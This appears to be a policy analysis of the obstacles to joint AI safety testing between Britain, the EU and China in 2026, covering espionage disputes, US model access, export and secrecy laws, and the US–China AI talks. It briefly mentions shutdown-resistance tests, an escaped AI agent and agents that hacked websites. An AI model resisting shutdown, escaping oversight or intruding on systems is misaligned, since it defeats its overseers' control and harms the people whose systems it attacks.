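On 30 September 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned universities about a funder called the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 had concluded that the institute mainly funds research that helps China's Ministry of State Security to spy. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to its projects, including some on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*. MI5 accepted that many of them had acted in good faith. The Chinese embassy called the allegations false and urged British intelligence to stop undermining research cooperation, according to Hindustan Times' *UK spy agency MI5 accuses Chinese institution of espionage*.

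Five weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published its annual review. The centre judged that China very probably intends to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and is in the best position to do so, according to The Standard's *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report 'smears' China*. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, replied that such claims would damage mutual trust and Britain's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*.

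Other European governments have made similar accusations. In May 2025 Czechia blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for a long campaign against its Foreign Ministry. The EU supported the Czech government, and China denied involvement.

Chinese experts have suspicions too. In Global Times' *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese cybersecurity company Antiy argued that Western governments want to keep the ability to attack with AI while denying others a deterrent. The newspaper cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model in offensive operations. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, so a Chinese developer might reasonably fear that GCHQ would learn of any model weaknesses it disclosed to AISI.

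British officials have the same worry about sharing material with China. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so the Shanghai AI Laboratory could hardly promise to keep British material from the Ministry of State Security.

This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. To measure whether a model can break into a power company's network, evaluators need a realistic copy of the network and at least one attack that works, to show that the task is possible. Sharing the test with a partner therefore means sharing the attack too. Pathogen tests have the same problem, as described earlier.

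An official project would at least avoid MI5's complaint about a funder that concealed its ties to the state, because AISI and a Chinese laboratory would know who they were dealing with. They could then share only material that would do no harm if the other side's spies read it, such as a test of whether an agent lets a shutdown script run on a simulated computer. This rule would exclude most of the biology and hacking tests that governments care about most, and no arrangement between institutes fully solves that problem.

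### Britain's reliance on American models

AISI sees unreleased American models only if their developers agree, and in September 2026 it became clear that the White House also influences access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

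Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A US official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

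The restriction didn't last. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called this a reversal of American policy that Narayan had lobbied for. But Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

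None of these reports gives AISI's contacts with China as a reason for the American request, so the fear that AISI would lose its access by running a joint test with China is an inference, though a sensible one. AISI learns how to get the most out of a model partly by working on unreleased American systems. If it taught those techniques to a Chinese institute, an American company could fairly ask whether AISI was also revealing the weaknesses of the company's product. The White House has now shown that it can act quickly on this kind of concern.

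The September episode also supports the opposite argument, because AISI lost access without any known offence involving China. Staying away from Chinese institutes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep that access. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argued in July that relying only on closeness to Washington made less and less sense, although it accepted that the frontier models and most of the computing power are still in the United States. Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" on AI, which would be difficult without any technical contact with one of the two leading AI powers.

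AISI could reduce the risk by giving the Chinese project to staff who work only on published models and by telling Washington about it in advance. American objections might also have weakened. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). It would then be hard for the US to object to Britain doing the same with harmless tasks.

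The EU is less exposed on this point because the AI Office's legal powers over American developers don't depend on what the White House thinks of the office's other contacts. But those powers cover only models on the EU market, so the office also depends mostly on goodwill to see models before release.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Britain tied itself more closely to American policy on 15 November 2026, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, the US-led group on the AI supply chain. *Secure Foundations* (Tulsa Today, 2026) reprints the State Department's release with the full text. The signatories agree to protect "sensitive technologies" together with the critical infrastructure behind AI, such as ports, power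 supplies and communications networks. The text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name, though according to a footnote some signatories use the term to mean artificial intelligence.

The definition of sensitive technologies could affect testing because it includes knowledge as well as goods and software. It covers knowledge essential to AI supply chains if that knowledge could give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or if its "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant security risks.

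On any normal reading, this definition would not cover a set of harmless tasks, since they give nobody a military advantage and are not essential to making AI. It might well cover AISI's best methods for getting a model to hack. The word "unauthorized" also leaves room for a government to approve an exchange. The declaration does not name China or mention safety tests.

It does not bind anyone either. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* calls it a political understanding that does not commit money or allocate production. Its effect on testing will depend more on five proposed working groups, one of which would deal with AI security and resilience. If that group drew up a common list of knowledge to withhold, British officials would find it much harder to make their own exceptions for China. There is no public sign yet that it plans one.

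Mao Ning responded for China the next day, saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive groups, VOA reported. Mao did not single out any signatory or threaten consequences in these remarks. The response was milder than the Foreign Ministry's reaction to the British cybersecurity review 12 days earlier, perhaps because Xi Jinping was about to meet Donald Trump.

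The EU's position is less settled. The Commission signed the original Pax Silica declaration in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The American official in charge expected it to sign the San Francisco text in late November, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026), but it is unconfirmed whether they did. Key4biz reports that Brussels had reservations about vague definitions, the reference to superintelligence, and possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate.

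A separate American rule may create a more practical difficulty. On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department released a measure to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to Tseng in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to Beijing. A secured test site in Singapore, an option discussed earlier, would probably run on such chips. It is unclear whether the rule would apply to a Chinese research institute that only took part in a test there, so the partners would need Washington to clarify this before they built the site.

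### Export controls, research security and secrecy laws

**British law** affects a joint test because the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to do something that one knows, or ought reasonably to know, is likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service in its UK-related activities. Kingsley Napley's *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026) explains that, since the alert, academics can no longer say they were unaware of the Chinese funder's ties. A British university team that wanted to work with a Chinese laboratory would now have to trace the Chinese side's funding. The law firm advises universities to use the government's advice team for research partnerships.

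A written agreement between the governments would help, because the Act provides a defence for people whose conduct follows an agreement to which the United Kingdom is a party. This is a good practical reason to put a joint test under the official dialogue instead of leaving it to universities.

Britain also controls exports of knowledge. Mondaq's *MI5 Warning* points out that sending controlled technology abroad without a licence can be a crime under the Export Control Act 2002 and the Export Control Order 2008, even if nothing physical leaves the country. Whether a licence is needed depends on the technology, the destination, the user and the purpose. The control lists cover know-how for producing certain pathogens and developing some hacking software. Since 2022 the government has also been able to require a licence for unlisted items if they are meant for China's armed forces, police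 or security services.

These controls generally don't apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research. The entries on hacking tools also exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. So a notice about an escaped AI agent would raise fewer legal problems than a joint hacking exercise.

**EU law** has similar controls and exceptions in its 2021 dual-use regulation, although member states issue the licences. The EU also limits Chinese participation in Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. Organisations based in China can't take part in "innovation actions", the projects closest to a marketable product, even without funding. The 2026–27 work programme adds restrictions in sensitive fields, including AI, which vary between calls for proposals. These limits make Horizon a poor source of money for a joint test, but they don't forbid a test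 in which each side pays its own staff and computing costs.

**Chinese law** is harder for outsiders to predict. The 2021 Data Security Law requires a security assessment before certain "important data" leaves the country. It also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The EU AI Office can fine companies, so Chinese authorities could plausibly treat it as such a body. AISI has no enforcement powers, so this rule is less of an obstacle to working with it.

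China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, protects state secrets and also "work secrets", which are other matters whose release could harm an agency's work. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests. Neither category has clear limits. A researcher at a government-backed laboratory who found that a Chinese model helped with cyberattacks might not know whether the records of that finding were safe to send to London, and would have good reason not to send them.

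A more specific Chinese rule, from 2021, forbids passing information about an undisclosed software flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The maker must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days. If agents in a joint exercise discovered a real flaw in a Chinese product, much as OpenAI's agents found one in July, the Chinese team couldn't tell its British partner about it. If the British team found the flaw and told the maker, the Chinese government would soon know too.

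Since China relaxed its data rules in 2024, data from academic cooperation can leave the country without a security assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. Together, these laws divide the material that could be shared roughly as follows, though a licensing official might judge a particular case differently.

| Material | British and EU law | Chinese law |
| --- | --- | --- |
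| Harmless tasks and results from a published model | Usually no licence needed | Usually no assessment needed |
| Hacking tasks with working attack code | May need an export licence | Undisclosed flaws can't go to a foreign partner |
| Pathogen questions with answers | May need a licence, which officials could well refuse | Secrecy and export rules could apply |
| Records of an unreleased model's weaknesses | Developer's consent, and confidentiality rules in the EU | Could count as important data or a work secret |

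Lawyers should therefore check the exact materials before the two sides announce a project. For the harmless tasks and published models recommended earlier, the law mostly adds paperwork and delay.

Chinese officials often respond to such restrictions by accusing Europeans of "overstretching" national security. Ambassador Zheng made this complaint about Britain just before the 2025 dialogue. In June 2026, *A new starting point for China-EU relations*, an article in The Parliament Magazine arguing China's case, asked the EU not to do the same. The complaint has some merit. A university that refuses every Chinese partner because one funder had ties to intelligence also loses projects that would not have helped anyone spy.

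But China defines security at least as broadly. Its national security white paper of May 2025 opposed overstretching the concept, yet included AI among the more than 20 fields of its "big security" doctrine, according to AI Safety in China. Chinese evaluators often can't know in advance what an official will decide is secret, whereas their British colleagues can read the UK's control lists before sending a file.

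### The people who talk are not the people who test

An arms control official and a Foreign Office director led the May 2025 dialogue, and the readout doesn't mention AISI or any Chinese laboratory. Such officials can agree that testing is worthwhile, but they can't settle how many times to run each task, or whether an AI agent that pauses halfway through a fraud has passed or failed the test.

Suppose a researcher at AISI wants to know which settings the Shanghai AI Laboratory used. If all communication goes through diplomats, the question passes from AISI to the Foreign Office, then to China's Foreign Ministry, then to the laboratory, and the answer comes back the same way. If each of these six handovers takes a week, one answer takes six weeks. A test involves dozens of such questions, and the developer might replace the model before the researcher has all the answers.

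Direct correspondence between researchers has its own limits, because a laboratory can't decide what its government will allow it to share or commit the Cyberspace Administration to act on the results. After the MI5 alert, an unofficial exchange would also make British universities nervous.

Arms control officials know how to combine diplomacy with technical work. In 1976, governments gave a group of seismologists a mandate to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. The group designed and ran international trials for two decades before countries signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Sun Xiaobo's department deals with that treaty and would understand this approach.

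An AI version could be quite small. The official dialogue would appoint five or six testers from each side, list the models and tasks they may use, and let them write to each other directly. Diplomats would get a report every few months and handle anything outside the list. The Chinese side would need someone from the industry ministry or the Cyberspace Administration who could approve routine exchanges. Britain's AISI already works from the Cabinet Office, so it mainly needs a clear instruction rather than a new structure.

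An EU mandate would also have to separate testing from enforcement, because Chinese companies would otherwise have little reason to be open. A national institute could run the tests with the Chinese laboratory, while AI Office staff could comment on the method without receiving a developer's confidential records.

### Changes of government and talks without a plan

Britain has had three foreign secretaries since the first AI dialogue: David Lammy, Yvette Cooper and Ed Miliband. China has had the same foreign minister, Wang Yi, throughout, and Sun still headed the Arms Control Department in 2026. Cooper told Wang on 2 June that Britain wanted to advance "institutional dialogue", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Starmer resigned less than three weeks later. Miliband soon replaced Cooper, and the department that had been responsible for AISI also changed.

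Chen, Shen and Sun (2026) pointed out in *Xi Holds Phone Talks with British PM* that Burnham was the seventh British prime minister in a decade. They quoted Zhao Junjie, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who called British policy towards China after Brexit "increasingly volatile" and blamed strategic anxiety, domestic opponents of China and American influence. Global Times, the Chinese Communist Party newspaper that published the article, had no incentive to discuss Beijing's part in this. Still, a Chinese laboratory would take a risk by assigning staff to a two-year project that the next British government might drop.

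Burnham seems to want continuity. According to the Chinese readout of his September call with Xi, he promised a consistent China policy and high-level contacts. But the two governments already had another dispute, over British Steel. In July, China's commerce ministry objected strongly to the nationalisation of the Chinese-owned company and promised to protect its owner's interests.

Disputes of this kind can stop unrelated technical talks. In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Sun had led the Chinese delegation at the previous round. Sun's department also leads the AI dialogue with Britain, which Beijing could suspend just as easily. British ministers could also suspend it, for instance after a serious cyberattack.

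The talks are easier to interrupt because little about them is public. Neither the UK nor the EU has published a work plan with China on AI, so if nothing happens for a year, parliaments and journalists cannot point to a missed deadline or a broken promise. A new minister also has very little to work from except a summary written by the other side.

Toledo, the EU's ambassador, made a related complaint at the May 2026 conference in Beijing. He said that dialogue is necessary "but dialogue alone is not enough" and asked for words to lead to action. The Brussels Times reported that the complaint was mostly about other matters, including market access, subsidies and China's position on Russia's war against Ukraine. It applies equally well to AI, though the EU shares the responsibility because the Commission could have proposed a specific project after 2023.

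The simplest way to protect cooperation from political change would be to keep the first joint test small enough for the institutes to publish the method and results within six months, since most ministers stay in office that long. Civil servants at AISI and researchers in Shanghai could repeat the test each year with newer models, and publish a one-page plan so that their next ministers know what to expect. A serious crisis would stop the testing, but the two sides could still use the method and results when they resumed.

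### Which obstacles would good relations remove?

The table ranks the obstacles by how much of each would remain if China and its European partners settled their main political disputes. It lists the danger of the test material separately from the disputes over spying because only the disputes depend on politics.

| Obstacle | What would remain if Europe and China got on well |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Dangerous test material | Nearly all of it |
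| 2. Dependence on the United States | Nearly all of it, unless Washington and Beijing also got on well |
| 3. Diplomats talk, laboratories test | All of it until someone changes the arrangement, which would be cheap |
| 4. Export, research and secrecy laws | The laws themselves, though officials would approve more |
| 5. Spying and hacking disputes | Some spying, but fewer disputes that stop other work |
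| 6. Interrupted talks | Changes of government, but fewer suspensions |

Dangerous material is the first obstacle because even allies withhold it from one another. A question that teaches someone how to make a virus is just as dangerous if a careless ally has it. Britain's dependence on the United States is the second because Britain can't fix it by negotiating with China. The EU's AI Office would have more freedom in this respect than Britain's AISI.

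The obstacles are ranked by how long they would last, not by priority. The separation of diplomats from testers would last indefinitely if neither government acted, but the two could end it with a short exchange of letters. Spying disputes rank near the bottom but are the most likely to stop a project in 2027.

### A precedent from nuclear security

American and Chinese nuclear scientists have tried something similar. In the mid-1990s the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, began technical exchanges with their Chinese counterparts, including the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. One main subject was how to guard and account for plutonium and enriched uranium so that nobody could steal any unnoticed. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for this together at a nuclear institute in Beijing.

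The programme had solved several of the problems described above. Its participants were the people who did the technical work, and their governments had approved the contacts. They had also found a subject that was useful but not dangerous. A camera, a tamper-proof seal or a system for counting containers helps to protect plutonium without revealing how to build a warhead. Harmless test tasks and good record-keeping could play the same role in AI.

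Even so, the laboratory exchanges stopped after a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, accused China in 1999 of stealing the designs of American nuclear warheads. China denied it, but the wider suspicion was enough to end the exchanges, and nobody had to show that the work on seals and cameras had leaked a secret. The two governments later resumed work on nuclear security and opened a training centre for it in Beijing in 2016.

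This is a discouraging precedent for AISI, which would be working with China in a similar climate. It is a reason to keep a written record of everything the two sides exchange, so that ministers can produce it at the first accusation, and to choose work that each side can continue alone if the other has to stop.

The comparison with nuclear security fails in several ways, most of which make cooperation on AI harder. Guards can detect a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy an AI model without removing anything. Nuclear scientists also agreed on what a failure looked like, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to score some behaviour.

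The laboratories in the nuclear programme worked for their governments, whereas AISI would need the goodwill of American companies, and a Chinese institute might need that of Chinese ones. A long pause would also do more harm to work on AI. A good lock on a plutonium store stays useful for decades, so scientists who stopped in 1999 could resume much of the work years later. An AI test can become useless within months, once models solve it easily or developers have trained them on its questions.

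AI cooperation is easier in one respect, because two AI institutes can download the same model and run the same tasks without travelling. The nuclear scientists had to visit each other's country to demonstrate their equipment, and those visits were part of what made American politicians suspicious.

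## Do the UK and EU channels matter now that Washington and Beijing are talking?

The UK and EU channels still matter, but for fewer things than in 2025. Since May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI at three meetings and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is more than Britain or the EU has managed with Beijing. Europeans can contribute most when AI incidents affect their own systems and in working out the details of testing and reporting, but they have little influence over how fast the leading developers go.

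### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Later that year Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little else followed until Xi and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

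Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua think tank CISS, expected a wider agenda than in 2024, with topics such as youth employment, and thought the talks would go better if disputes over chips stayed in separate meetings. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials saw safety talks as useful to Washington because they offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

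The two governments then added AI to their trade negotiations, where the subject of chips is hard to avoid. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI discussion in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations in New York, according to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the presidents agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

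China and the United States even count their AI meetings differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted China's commerce ministry calling the New York talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, which allows for the earlier talks in Geneva. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) accordingly called the session planned for November the "next round", but the American government described that session as the inaugural one, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

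Trump set limits straight away, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, and claiming a US lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which could be as useful as the AI channel if an incident involved weapons.

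*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time was short in September and specific issues would wait until November. It lists three realistic subjects for the November talks: how to classify and grade AI risks, which resembles Liu Chong's proposal for a shared vocabulary; which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if a side fails to report them; and how to give more countries a say. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release.

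It is unconfirmed whether the November session took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th, but no account of the meeting has come to light. It may have been postponed, since the 27th was the day after Thanksgiving, an awkward date for an American delegation. Officials may also have discussed the same issues in Shenzhen a week earlier. Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that Bessent had said in September that officials would continue their AI talks there.

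Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side put it in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

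The Chinese version is broader and vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said the next day he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, but it is unclear what these would be. It is also unconfirmed whether the incident channel is working yet.

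### Burnham's plan for the G20

In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI would top the agenda. He wants G20 members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and he asked AISI to publish its directors' letter about self-improving AI the same afternoon. The table compares the four guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office announced with the closest measures that Washington and Beijing have agreed or planned.

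| Burnham's guardrail | Nearest US–China equivalent | What the compact would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Human involvement in major military operations, by Bessent's account | Civilian systems |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Planned channel between governments | Openness towards the public, and reports from companies |
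| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Planned exchange of testing practices | Outside checks on companies |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | "Protocol" on non-state groups, announced in May | A text that more countries accept |

The compact would set more demanding terms for companies than anything the United States and China have agreed bilaterally. That makes it more useful but harder to pass, because the G20 works by consensus. VOA reported that Trump said at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The G20 has also had trouble agreeing on texts lately. In early September, a Yuyuan Tantian headline mentioned China's regret that one G20 meeting had ended without a communiqué.

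Beijing could easily accept the first guardrail, since Xi had told Trump much the same thing 11 days earlier. The third would be harder to accept, because no Chinese rule provides for independent experts inside the laboratory.

Burnham also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Whether AISI has done so is unconfirmed. The timing is good, because Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The British Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

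The sentence in the announcement most relevant to the China track is Burnham's statement that he was opening AISI's expertise "to other countries". He neither named nor excluded China, so the offer, taken literally, includes it. The offer's stated purpose of making frontier models safe also fits China better than most countries, because few others build such models. But Burnham probably had allies and smaller states in mind, given AISI's dependence on American companies. It is unconfirmed whether Beijing has replied. Beijing could find out fairly easily whether the offer extends to China by asking AISI to help evaluate a Chinese model whose weights are already public.

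### Macron's call and the UN dialogue

Burnham had already advertised AISI's expertise three weeks earlier, on a call about AI that President Emmanuel Macron chaired on 9 November. He said Britain would try to advance international AI standards during its G20 presidency, according to *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Downing Street named no participants besides the two leaders, so it is unclear whether anyone from China or the EU institutions joined. The Élysée published its Paris Call on the same day, which suggests the two are connected. If so, France and Britain are promoting overlapping plans for evaluating frontier models, and merging them before either country takes its own to Beijing would help.

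The United Nations offers a much larger forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, and scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue and the panel deal only with non-military AI. The dialogue's co-chairs end each session with a summary, so no country has to accept a negotiated text. The EU's and China's July proposals are unconfirmed, but their general positions are fairly clear.

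In September a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue with Washington marked a change in China's position, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to talk to the Americans. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports the same answer.

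Beijing had combined the two approaches before. In November 2025 Xi promoted his plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization at an APEC summit, soon after making a trade deal with Trump, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

The EU supports the UN process too, but it regulates AI through its own law and works with like-minded partners in the G7. The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI in international bodies. Europeans can therefore use the UN to find common ground with China when the United States won't take part, though any agreement is likely to be general.

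### When the larger talks stop

The events of 2024 to 2026 only partly support the argument that the UK and EU channels can continue when relations between Washington and Beijing worsen. The US and China held no known official meeting devoted to AI for about two years after their Geneva talks. Britain held its dialogue with China halfway through that gap, but no follow-up has been confirmed, and the EU and China apparently held no digital dialogue in those years.

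A second channel is most useful if it breaks down for different reasons from the first. The US–China AI talks are part of the trade consultations, and the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, The Straits Times reported. A new tariff fight could interrupt them without affecting the British dialogue, which the arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry leads. Britain's disputes with China, over spying, Hong Kong and British Steel, are mostly separate from America's. The EU's talks are less protected because its most regular channel to Beijing is also about trade. A crisis over Taiwan would probably stop all three sets of talks.

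### Drafts and expertise

The UK and EU channels could also prepare texts for the US–China channel, where much remains to be drafted. The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that the usefulness of the US–China hotline depends on whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end, according to The Straits Times. Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. British and Chinese officials could try out answers to these questions with less at stake. Yuyuan Tantian reported that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, similarly thought his state could test cooperation with China before the federal government did.

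The EU already has text that negotiators could use. The incident-reporting rules in its Code of Practice cover much of the Chinese list for November. But there is no sign that American or Chinese negotiators have borrowed from any European document. Washington also has firm views on wording, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence".

European expertise is a stronger reason to value the UK and EU channels than European drafting. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposes that the US and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The AI Act already sets such requirements for the most powerful models sold in Europe, and AISI has tested models before release since its early days. Trump's wish not to "open it up" suggests that American officials may keep the exchange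 of testing practices quite general, which would give Chinese evaluators reason to look elsewhere for detail.

So far this advantage is theoretical, with no known case of AISI or the AI Office running a test with a Chinese institute. If Bessent's exchange becomes detailed, Beijing will be able to learn about testing from the US government, which is closest to the companies building the models.

### Does Beijing still need the Europeans?

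China gives Washington priority. A vice-premier leads its AI talks with the United States, while a department head led those with Britain. The EU also had a vice-premier as its counterpart once, in 2023. Xi has discussed AI with Trump three times this year, but neither China nor Britain mentioned AI in the passages they published from his call with Burnham.

Despite this priority, Beijing has also approached others. In July it agreed with four Nordic countries to strengthen AI dialogue, and in October it reportedly offered the Commission a place in its new AI organisation. European partners make China's claim to speak for a wider world more credible, but Beijing could get that diplomatic benefit from a meeting that produced no technical work.

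China also seems able to keep disputes over American-led groups separate from its talks. When a reporter asked whether the San Francisco Declaration would affect the Shenzhen meeting, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said that the two sides were in contact about the meeting, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Three days later, Xi met the US president, whose government had organised the declaration. Refusing talks with Britain for signing it would be inconsistent, though governments sometimes punish a smaller country for what they tolerate from a larger one.

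### Whose models, and whose incidents?

Europe matters least on slowing AI development, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models. Washington and Beijing would have to make any deal to slow down, and Europeans could do little more than encourage it. But the two governments are not close to one, and their talks are unlikely to achieve much on this soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI "grand bargain" or arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump was willing to allow talks partly out of confidence in America's lead.

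Incidents are different because the victims can be in any country. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Bessent has said that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. The British government might learn nothing about such a case from a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

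The most practical reason for Britain and the EU to keep their own contacts in Beijing is to get information without relying on Washington. Suppose British investigators traced an attack on a hospital to an altered copy of a Chinese open-weight model. They would want to ask the developer which safeguards the original had and whether the same alteration had turned up elsewhere. They could ask through the Americans, but Washington would have its own priorities and might not pass on everything it heard.

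### Acting against American wishes

Britain has sided with the United States several times. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI, and in November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration. The EU also coordinates its China policy with the United States. Senior officials from both held the eighth round of their dialogue on China in Brussels in late 2026, the first since September 2024, according to Elbalad News' *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل*. They discussed economic security and foreign policy.

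Britain and the EU have, however, been willing to differ from Washington over meetings and shared evidence. Britain held its AI dialogue with China in May 2025, when Washington had none, and no American objection is known. Britain, the EU and China all backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the United States did not back. Neither Britain nor the EU has tested whether Washington would tolerate technical work alongside a Chinese institute.

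The US–China dialogue makes such work easier to defend for now. If those talks collapse, the UK and EU channels will become more valuable, but Washington will also be more likely to object to them. It would then be easier to continue an existing joint test, with its method and materials already public, than to start a new one.
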